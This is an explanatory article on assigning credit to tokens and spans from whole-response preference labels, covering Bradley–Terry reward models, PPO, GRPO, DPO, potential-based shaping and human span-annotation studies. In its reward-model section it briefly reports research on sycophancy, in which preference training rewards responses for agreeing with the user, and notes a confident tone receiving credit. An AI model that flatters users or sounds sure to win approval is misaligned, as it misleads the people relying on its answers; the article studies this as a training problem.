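# Assigning Credit to Tokens and Spans from Whole-Response Preference Labels

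## What is credit assignment, and why does one preference label leave it open?

Companies that build AI assistants train their language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. Usually a person, called the rater, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Credit assignment means deciding how much each part of the two responses contributed to the choice. The label covers only whole responses, so finding out which words mattered requires asking for more information or inferring the answer.

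Suppose a rater compares two responses to the prompt "How far away is the Moon?" and prefers the first. The first response reads, "Great question! The Moon is 348,000 km from Earth." The second reads, "The Moon is 384,000 km from Earth. That is an average, and the distance varies over the month." The first response opens politely, gets the figure wrong by swapping two digits, and leaves out the caveat.

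She could have preferred the first response for several reasons. She may have liked the greeting and not looked closely at the number. She may have found the caveat pedantic. She may have believed the wrong figure, in which case the correct one counted against the second response. Or she may have noticed the mistake and counted it against the first response, but valued a short, friendly answer more. The label is the same in every case.

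What a developer would want from training depends on why the rater preferred the first response. If she preferred it for the greeting, the model should perhaps greet people more often, but what it writes about the Moon shouldn't change. Training on the label alone can make the wrong figure more likely along with the greeting. Localisation is the degree to which assigned credit falls on the text the rater reacted to, whether or not that text is true. If she preferred the first response because she believed 348,000, good localisation puts the credit on 348,000.

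Raters miss some errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and a different group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less sure of themselves, and carefully annotated a subset of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors relative to these annotations, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Raters may therefore be more likely to miss an error such as "the Moon is 348,000 km away" when it is stated flatly.

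Knowing what a rater cares about in general is also not enough to tell which part of a response influenced her. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features the survey did not ask about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusal, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures built to match the seven qualities. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour individual responses that scored higher on the matching text measure. Concrete complaints were more informative, as participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. In the Moon example, a rater's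 stated concern for accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the digits influenced her, while a complaint about long-windedness would be at least some evidence that the caveat did.

### From a label to a score

Most preference training reads labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

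$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The model therefore allows for a rater who occasionally picks the lower-scoring response. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability. The formula uses only the total score of each response, so many different ways of dividing a total over the words fit the same labels.

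A reward model is a network that learns these scores from labels. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction, an engineer takes a language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal representation at the end of the response into a single number. Language models read and write text in tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word, and the representation at the last token can draw on everything before it. Training minimises the loss

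$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by one point contributes a loss of about 0.31. The same pair in the wrong order contributes about 1.31.

Any feature that separates the two Moon responses can reduce this loss, so the reward model may learn to score responses by the greeting, the digits or the missing caveat. Other pairs in the dataset narrow the choice. If polite openings win across thousands of unrelated questions, the greeting becomes a better predictor of which response wins. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) pooled 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of helpfulness judgments, used GPT-4 to describe the responses by 24 features, and estimated each feature's effect on which response won. Most of the estimates were only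 weakly correlated with one another, so those features' effects could be separated. The effects of explicit and implicit agreement with the user were too entangled to estimate separately with any reliability. Even a well-estimated effect is an average over many raters and prompts, so it can make some explanations of the Moon label more likely than others but can't show which one was true of this rater.

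### From a score to tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm requires a description of writing as a series of decisions. In the token-level decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling.

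The reward in this process is zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole score. Practitioners usually add a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this penalty only keeps the model close to the reference and carries no information about how to earn a better score. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it a contradiction that developers learn the score as if a response were a single action and then optimise it token by token.

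Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, uses a value function to turn the reward for a whole response into credit for each token. The value function is an additional network, usually as large as the language model, that predicts from any unfinished text how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is how much more final reward it is expected to lead to than the model's average choice at the same point. Leaving the drift penalty aside, one can estimate the advantage as the value after the token minus the value before it.

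Suppose the model's answers to the Moon question score 0.5 on average, so the value at the prompt is 0.5. Answers that begin with "Great question!" average 0.8, so the greeting's tokens have a combined advantage of 0.3. If the wrong figure doesn't affect the reward model's score, writing "348,000" leaves the expected score at 0.8 and has an advantage of zero. Stopping without the caveat raises the score to its final 0.9, an advantage of 0.1. The advantages add up to 0.4, which is the final score minus the value at the prompt.

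PPO then adjusts the probability of each token it has sampled, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Once the ratio passes the limit in that direction, clipping removes the incentive to push it further, which keeps each update small.

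Ordinary PPO already performs a kind of credit assignment, although Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that researchers still dispute how good the learned value estimates are for language models. Other popular algorithms have no value network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a response scores above the others because it is charming, any wrong digits in it are reinforced too. Both PPO and GRPO distribute the reward model's score across tokens. If that score reflects the wrong reasons for people's preferences, even a perfect value function will pass the error on to individual tokens.

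### Training on the labels directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ straight on the preference labels with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

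This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by a scaled log-ratio. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, supplies the baseline. Long or unusual responses have low probabilities under any language model. Dividing by the reference probability corrects for this, so the loss depends on how much training has changed each response's probability. As in RLHF, a larger value of the constant $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily.

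Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the loss gives every token of the preferred response the same weight. In the Moon pair, each token of "348,000" gets the same weight as each token of "Great question!" The sum also splits into one term per token, called the implicit token reward, which researchers have since tried to interpret as credit.

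### Two reasons for wanting token rewards

A token reward is a number assigned to one token, by any method. Researchers want token rewards for two reasons, which they do not always distinguish in their papers.

One purpose of credit assignment is to make optimisation easier. A single reward after several hundred decisions is a sparse signal, which makes reinforcement learning slow and unstable. Chan and colleagues therefore spread the reward model's score over the response, and report faster and more stable training in their experiments. They also argue that the change is safe, because a model that is optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the old one. Their proof does not depend on how the score is divided, so a random division would be equally safe, even though it would not show what a rater liked.

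The other reason to assign credit is to find out what the rater meant. People who want to audit a dataset, or to stop a model from learning wrong figures along with politeness, need credit to go to the right parts of a response, and a better-trained model is only indirect evidence that it does. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which its developers had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and a comparison between different models cannot isolate the cause, but we would expect this result if a confident tone had received some of the credit for good answers.

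Zhang warns against using "credit" for several quantities at once, including how well a token predicts the outcome and how much it causally contributed. Measuring the causal contribution means comparing the expected reward with the actual token to the expected reward with a stated alternative, keeping everything else the same. To test this with a rater, we could correct only the digits in the first Moon response and ask her to choose again. If she makes the same choice, the digits did not determine her original choice. Ordinary preference datasets contain few such repeats, and methods for assigning credit differ mainly in what they use instead.

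The most direct approach is to ask raters to mark the stretches of text, or spans, that they liked or disliked. A second family of methods divides a trained reward model's score among the tokens, based on the model's attention weights, as Chan and colleagues do, or on how the score changes when words are deleted or the response is cut short. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a recent example, divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens within each sentence. Its shares are never negative, and the score of the whole response determines the direction of the update. If a response scores above the baseline, a wrong figure in it can therefore be encouraged less than the tokens around it, but it can't be discouraged.

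Some researchers instead train the reward model from the outset to give a reward to each token or segment (a stretch of text that an algorithm cuts out), using only preference labels. Others compute token rewards from the difference between a DPO-trained model and its reference model. A last group changes the preference loss itself so that some tokens count more than others during training.

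## Can the reward of each token be recovered from comparisons of whole responses?

Suppose the model answers the Moon question with "About 348,000 km", which we count as three tokens. Their rewards might be (0, −2, 0) if the wrong figure lowered the score, or (−2, 0, 0) if the word "About" did. Standard RLHF puts the whole score on the last token, which gives (0, 0, −2). All three sets add up to −2, so the Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction for each: a 12 per cent chance that the rater prefers this response to one with a total of 0.

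No comparison of complete responses can show whether "About" is penalized, even if correct answers also begin with that word. If "About 384,000 km" has a total reward of 0 and only the figure matters, its token rewards are (0, 0, 0). But rewards of (−2, 2, 0) give the same total by deducting two points for "About" and adding them back when the correct figure follows. Both assignments are possible because a token's reward in the token-level decision process may depend on all the text before it.

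### The general case

Take any two functions, $r$ and $r'$, that give each token a reward based on the token and the text before it. Write $s_0$ for the prompt, $s_t$ for the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response, and $a_t$ for the token that comes next. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ give every complete response the same total. Now define

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \big[r'(s_i,a_i) - r(s_i,a_i)\big],$$

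the difference between the two functions accumulated on the way to $s_t$. Text grows only by appending, so every prefix has exactly one history and there is only one path to sum along. (In chess, where different moves can lead to the same position, we would first have to show that the route makes no difference.) Extending the sum by one token and rearranging gives

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

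$\Phi$ is zero at the prompt, where the sum is empty, and at the end of a complete response, where it is the difference between two equal totals. The two functions therefore differ by potential-based shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state, called the potential. Here the potential is $\Phi$, which in the Moon example is −2 after "About" and zero everywhere else.

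The converse also holds. If a potential is zero at the prompt and at the end of every complete response, the added terms sum to zero over each response, so every total stays the same. We can choose any value for the potential at each unfinished text. A response of 200 tokens passes through 199 unfinished texts, so knowing its total leaves 199 numbers undetermined.

Preference labels determine even a response's total reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The proof can absorb this constant by letting the potential at the prompt differ from zero.

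### What other kinds of judgment would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for general decision processes, including those where actions can have random effects. They assume unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) and a rater whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Such comparisons determine the reward function up to potential-based shaping, except for the rewards of steps that can never occur. Their setting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, but the token-level process usually weights them equally, so the token case needs the separate proof above.

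Asking raters for scores would not help much. Skalse and colleagues show that even if the data contained the exact total reward of every trajectory, this would remove only the constant added to all the totals, not the shaping ambiguity. Comparisons of trajectory fragments would remove the ambiguity entirely if the rater could compare any fragments, including single steps and empty ones. In the Moon example, she would have to say how much better or worse it is to add "348,000" after "About" than to add nothing. Ordinary preference datasets contain no such judgments. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) likewise notes that the whole-response Bradley–Terry model does not model preferences between partial responses.

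These theorems assume ideal data. We can infer the size of a gap in reward only from how often the rater picks the worse response, so if a rater never made a mistake, we could learn which of two responses has the higher reward but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are finite and that real people are unlikely to follow the assumed formula exactly. Both problems make the reward more ambiguous than it is in the proof.

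### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

The result about fragments also assumes that people judge a fragment by adding up the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher sum, though most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

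Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far a fragment falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have no random effects, the regret of a fragment is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward anyone could still collect from state $s$. The speeding car has high regret because its end state is so bad.

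To test the idea, they taught crowdworkers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards in dollars, and asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Regret predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This is fair evidence about a game whose rewards the players had just learned, but it may not apply to how people judge half-finished prose, because they aren't taught explicit rewards first.

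For two complete responses to the same prompt, summed reward and regret predict the same preferences. Both responses start from the same state, appending a token is deterministic, and no reward comes after the response ends. The $V^*$ terms therefore cancel, and the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward with the sign reversed. A rater who adds up each token's reward gives the same labels as one who adds up how much each token lowered the best total reward still achievable.

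The two raters would still score individual tokens differently. Under the regret account, a token's score is its optimal advantage, the change it makes to the best total still achievable. For "About 348,000 km", the optimal advantages are (0, −2, 0), even if we start from the rewards that put the penalty on "About". This is because a perfect answer is still possible after "About" but not after "348,000". The regret account therefore selects one set of token rewards from all those that fit the labels, but it relies on an assumption about the rater that whole-response labels cannot confirm.

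### Why an unchanged best policy proves little about credit

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the language model. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. For text, this is because a model's expected reward is the average of its responses' total rewards, weighted by how likely the model is to write each response. If every complete response keeps the same total, every model keeps the same expected reward, and the ranking of models stays the same. This holds even if a method uses later words to set a token's share of the reward.

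A total-preserving redistribution, whose token rewards add up to the original score or to a fixed positive multiple of it, therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. (If the objective includes a drift penalty, a multiple other than one changes the balance between reward and penalty, as a different $\beta$ would.) Chan and colleagues prove this for the case where the score is divided according to attention weights. Because the result also holds for a random division with the same total, it doesn't show that a method credits the right tokens.

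Shaping does not change exact advantages either, as Skalse and colleagues also show. Suppose that after "About" the model is equally likely to write the right figure or the wrong one, "348,000". If the rewards put a penalty of 2 on the wrong figure, the expected reward still to come after "About" is −1. Writing "348,000" brings −2, so its advantage is −1. If the rewards instead put the penalty on "About" and give +2 for the right figure, the expected reward still to come is +1. Writing "348,000" brings 0, so its advantage is again −1. The advantage of "About" is zero in both cases. With a perfect value function, PPO would therefore push the tokens in the same directions and by the same amounts under either set of rewards.

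Redistribution can affect training only because real value functions are imperfect. *S2T-RLHF* analyses an unfavourable case in which the predicted values are tiny compared with the final score. Nearly every token then receives an advantage with the same sign as that score, so training raises or lowers the probabilities of good and bad tokens together. Earlier rewards leave the value function less to predict, which may speed up learning even when they are assigned to the wrong tokens.

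### When the placement of credit changes what the model learns

Some methods use token rewards directly as advantages, without adding the rewards that come later, so it matters a great deal which token receives the reward. Training with rewards of (0, −2, 0) makes "348,000" less likely after "About", whereas (−2, 0, 0) makes "About" less likely and does not penalize the wrong figure. A correct answer with rewards of (−2, 2, 0) does not fix this, because the +2 applies only to "384,000" and the model still learns to avoid "About", which is harmless.

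Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward preserves the best policies but wastes computation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that always choosing the action with the highest optimal advantage gives an optimal policy, with no need to look ahead. They also argue that if people's preferences follow regret, an engineer who tries to fit a reward function to them actually fits an approximation of the optimal advantage. The best action in every state should have an advantage of exactly zero. Where the learned values miss this, using them as rewards can lead to different behaviour from choosing the action with the highest learned value.

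Placement also matters when a method weights tokens inside a preference loss. Plain DPO adds up its implicit token rewards with equal weight, so any shaping terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to show that token rewards related by shaping give the same preference probabilities. Doubling the weight of the second token breaks the cancellation. The rewards (0, −2, 0) now have a weighted total of −4, while (−2, 0, 0) still total −2. Against a response that scores 0, the first has a predicted 2 per cent chance of winning and the second has 12 per cent. The labels have not changed, so the loss can now separate two explanations it previously treated as equal only because the developer chose to count the second token double.

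Some experimental evidence suggests that this decision matters. *ConfPO* (2025) compares preference training on different subsets of tokens, selected by how confident the model was in them. Each version fit the preference labels with high accuracy on its own subset, but their alignment with human preferences developed differently, and training only on high-confidence tokens brought no gain.

Claiming to recover more from whole-response comparisons requires stronger assumptions. *TokenRatio* (2026), for example, claims to recover a token-level optimal policy from them, but it assumes its own token-level preference model.

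### What narrows the possibilities in practice

The refund in the Moon example works only if the reward for "384,000" can depend on whether "About" came before it. Suppose instead that every token has the same reward wherever it appears. If we compare "About 384,000 km" with "384,000 km", the reward for the figure is then on both sides and cancels. The longer answer should win 12 per cent of the time if "About" lowers the reward by two points, and half the time if it has no effect, so enough comparisons would show which is true. When rewards are fixed, seeing the same tokens in many pairs, alongside different tokens, gives us information about their rewards.

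Without that restriction, recurrence alone does not determine the token rewards, because a refund that applies only after "About" fits the new comparisons as well. The restriction also describes raters badly, since "384,000 km" is right for the Moon but wrong for Mars. Assuming fixed token rewards can therefore give a unique but wrong answer. Reward models built from language models use the whole prefix, so they could in principle learn the refund. If they usually learn something more sensible, it is presumably because training favours simpler patterns, which the proof does not take into account.

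Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study a less severe restriction, in which a response affects the rater only through a limited set of features, such as length, style and correctness. Data about one response then help predict reactions to another with the same features. This requires every combination of features to be possible in the data. If professional topics always came with a formal tone, no number of labels could separate the effect of the topic from that of the tone. Even a strong correlation between the two would greatly increase the number of labels needed.

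They also warn that who writes the prompts can skew a reward model. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions and like technical answers. A reward model trained on their labels together with everyone else's may overestimate how much lay readers like jargon. Token rewards derived from that model could then credit technical terms in a response that a lay reader chose for some other reason.

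Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions, in which the researcher changes one feature. For text, the natural form is a minimal pair, two responses that differ only in one short stretch, such as "About 348,000 km" and "About 384,000 km". If the wrong figure gets a reward of −2 and every other token gets 0, the totals are −2 and 0. If "About" gets −2 in both responses and a later token in the correct one gets +2, the totals are still −2 and 0. Every set of token rewards that fits the labels gives the same effect for the swap, because shaping cannot change a response's total.

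A minimal pair can therefore show how much worse the response becomes for this rater with "348,000" than with "384,000" when the rest of the text is unchanged, but it cannot give "348,000" a reward of its own. Swapping in "About 500 km" instead would give a different result. The surrounding text may matter too, since a rater might forgive a wrong digit more readily in a friendly answer than in a curt one.

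### Three things called credit

So far, the totals have represented the rater's own judgments. In practice, they usually come from a reward model, so papers on credit assignment may be measuring what moved the reward model's score, what changed the expected score as the language model wrote, or what the rater reacted to.

The original Moon response, "Great question! The Moon is 348,000 km from Earth," shows how much they can differ. Suppose the reward model gives it 0.9. Removing the greeting would lower the score to 0.6, adding the caveat about the varying distance would lower it to 0.7, and correcting the figure would not change it. Suppose also that the language model now opens every answer with "Great question!" and adds the caveat half the time. The expected score is then 0.8 from the prompt until the model either stops or begins the caveat. Finally, suppose the rater preferred this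 response because she believed the figure of 348,000, and would have chosen the other one for its caveat if both had given the same distance.

| Part of the response | Effect on the reward model's score | Advantage | Did it decide the rater's choice? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| "Great question!" | +0.3 | 0 | No |
| "348,000" | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Stopping without the caveat | +0.2 | +0.1 | No |

The greeting raised the score most, but it has no advantage because the model would have written it anyway. Only the decision to stop has a positive advantage, and a reader marking the visible words could easily miss it. The rater's reason was the figure, which gets no credit in either calculation.

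Editing the text and running the reward model again measures the edit's effect on the score. Sampling many continuations from before and after a token, and comparing their average scores, measures the token's advantage. Both procedures rely on the reward model's scores without checking them, so neither can show that the rater believed a false figure.

A reward model's score may also lack a single stable explanation. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports differences between similarly trained reward models and biases in how they represent human preferences. Two such models could rank the same pair of responses correctly and still assign credit to different words.

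## What do raters mark when they are asked to point at the text?

Developers can ask raters to mark the words they have in mind rather than guess them from scores. If the rater in the Moon example highlights "348,000" and ticks a box for "factually wrong", she provides information that no analysis of a reward model could. Such marks are the closest thing researchers have to a ground truth for localisation, and some studies score automatic methods against them. But their meaning depends on the instructions. Some annotators look for errors that fit a written definition, while others highlight whatever they liked or disliked.

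### Marking errors by category

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the method. Crowdworkers marked errors in paragraph-long answers that a small language model had written from supplied Wikipedia passages. The researchers grouped the errors into three categories and trained a separate reward model for each.

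| Category of error | Unit the reward model judges | Agreement between two annotators | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) |

A sub-sentence is a segment that an algorithm creates by splitting text at commas and semicolons. Wu and colleagues chose these units after two annotators had each marked the same 300 answers. The boundaries of their spans seldom matched exactly, but they usually agreed on whether a given sub-sentence or sentence contained an error. The agreement percentages include agreement by chance. Annotators called 75 per cent of answers incomplete, so two people who each applied that label at random to 75 per cent of answers would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

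During PPO training, each token receives the reward

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s output for segment $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The final term is the usual drift penalty. The relevance and factuality models output +1 for a clean segment and −1 for one with an error. In the main experiments, their weights were 0.3 and 0.5. "The Moon is 348,000 km from Earth" would gain 0.3 for relevance and lose 0.5 for the wrong figure, a total of −0.2. An irrelevant but accurate sentence of one clause would get +0.2. The reward goes to the last token of the sentence, so PPO still depends on its value function to attribute the penalty to "348,000".

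The annotators marked the errors, and the researchers chose how much weight to give each kind. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third and made them less factual and less complete.

Wu and colleagues compared their model, trained on marked errors, with one they trained by PPO on whole-response preferences from the same group of workers. On 200 test questions, human judges found fewer errors of fact and relevance in their model's answers. The judges rated those answers more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. On overall quality, their model won 61 times and lost 49 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The preference-based method was also weak, because its reward model ordered only 57.2 per cent of pairs correctly.

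Workers took about six minutes per question, whether they marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers with one another.

The workers marked errors and chose between answers in separate tasks, so their marks do not explain any particular preference label. They also applied the researchers' definition of relevance. A sentence counted as relevant only if it answered the question or gave background that a human-written reference answer also used, so an annotator should mark "Great question!" as irrelevant even if she likes it. Her mark would have no effect on training, because Wu and colleagues discarded most relevance spans shorter than five words as too minor.

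Another experiment, on toxic text, used no spans marked by people. After each sentence, an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the text so far, and the sentence's reward was the drop in that score. The average worst-case toxicity fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the model received one reward at the end. The researchers suggest that the sentence rewards helped by showing where the toxic content was. However, these rewards add up to a single score for the whole text, and splitting a score this way can speed up training even when the wrong sentences get the credit.

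### Marking likes and dislikes

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for their own reactions. In a pilot study, three people marked 100 responses and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy" or "I just disagree with it."

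Four new annotators then read pairs of long responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The responses answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. The annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked their reasons for each span. They could mark the same words twice, for example as good content in a bad style. After answering questions about each response as a whole, they chose the one they preferred.

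The dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. The marked text totals about 115,000 words, or roughly 80 words per span. Annotators were told to highlight whatever would let someone else check their point quickest, yet a typical mark covers a whole passage. For marks this long, the reasons an annotator ticked may be a better guide to what bothered them than where the mark begins and ends.

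CH-Wang and colleagues turned each marked response into a chain of revisions. They gave Llama the response, the annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document, and told it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Llama could also adjust neighbouring words to keep the text coherent. An automatic check rejected chains in which a step made several edits or scattered its changes. Every two consecutive versions in a chain form a training pair, with the later version preferred. The first pair is $(a^0, a^1)$, where $a^0$ is the original response and $a^1$ is the first revision. The 277 chains produced 1,303 pairs.

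Adjacent steps come close to minimal pairs. Suppose both versions open with the same text $p$ and close with the same text $s$, and differ only in the middle, where the preferred version has $u_w$ and the other has $u_l$. Write $h$ for a stretch's log-ratio between the trained and reference models. The quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss is then

$$\beta\big[h(u_w \mid p) - h(u_l \mid p) + h(s \mid p, u_w) - h(s \mid p, u_l)\big].$$

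The opening $p$ cancels, so if a step changes "348,000" to "384,000", the words "Great question! The Moon is" don't affect the loss. The words "km from Earth" appear in both versions but don't cancel exactly, because they follow different numbers. Their contribution should still be small, since they are about equally likely after either number. Two independently written Moon responses would differ in the greeting, the figure and the caveat, and all three would affect the loss.

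Real steps are less tidy than this. In one published example, an annotator disliked a remark about the toppings on a plate of nachos. Llama replaced a short sentence with two longer ones, so the versions differ in length and detail as well as in the point she raised.

### What the chains added to training

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several kinds of pair. Four human judges then made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The table gives Elo ratings fitted to the wins and losses. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

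| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites as model answers | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Annotator's choice between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent steps, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

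The model trained on adjacent steps leads the one trained on ordinary preference labels by 169 points, which implies that it would win about 73 per cent of the time. The lead is uncertain because there were so few human comparisons, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The models also differ in more than their training pairs. The one trained on adjacent steps first learned to imitate the final rewrites, and it used APO-down, a method related to DPO that suits pairs of similar texts. The imitation stage probably doesn't explain the lead, since on its own it left the rating almost unchanged.

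The table gives little evidence that training benefits from small, local differences. With the same number of pairs, full rewrites did about as well as adjacent steps, even though a full rewrite combines the fixes for every disliked span. First edits are just as local as later ones but did worse, perhaps because they always fix the earliest complaint and so offer less variety. The marks clearly helped produce better text, but the ratings don't show whether the model also learned which words the annotators disliked.

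No annotator compared the two versions in each adjacent pair. CH-Wang and colleagues built the training data on the assumption that every revision is an improvement, though they acknowledge that it may not be. A half-revised response could be worse than both the original and the final version if its style or aims have become inconsistent. Training on adjacent pairs with plain DPO sometimes made the model degenerate catastrophically.

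The chains also leave out most of what people liked, because only disliked spans lead to edits. If a rater prefers the first Moon response for its greeting, she might mark "Great question!" as liked, but no training pair would isolate the greeting. Llama received the liked spans when rewriting, so at best they kept it from changing good text.

### Penalizing marked errors directly

Translation researchers have collected span annotations for years. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, professional translators mark each error in a translation and give its category and severity. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained directly on such marks, without a reward model. They used about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations from the 2020 and 2021 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Error spans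 covered on average 11.0 per cent of the tokens in the English–German translations and 13.6 per cent in the Chinese–English ones.

For each error span, the method adds the loss

$$-|w|\log(1 - p_{\text{span}}),$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole span after the preceding text. The weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. Tokens before the first error count as good examples, and training makes them more likely. Correct tokens after the first error have no effect, because they continue a text that the improved model should no longer write.

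The loss covers a whole span because some tokens inside it may be harmless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a translation that uses "a blessing in disguise" instead of the correct "a blessing in adversity". If the tokenizer splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise", only "dis" is a mistake, since "guise" is the natural way to finish the word.

A short calculation shows how the loss separates them. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.2, and gives "guise" a probability of 0.99 once it has written "dis". A loss that penalized each token separately would push down the raw score behind each token in proportion to its probability, so "guise" would receive almost five times as strong a push as "dis". The span loss pushes with a strength of

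$$\frac{p_{\text{span}}}{1-p_{\text{span}}}\,(1-p_t),$$

which is about 0.2 for "dis" and less than 0.003 for "guise". Almost all the blame goes to the point where the model could easily have written something else.

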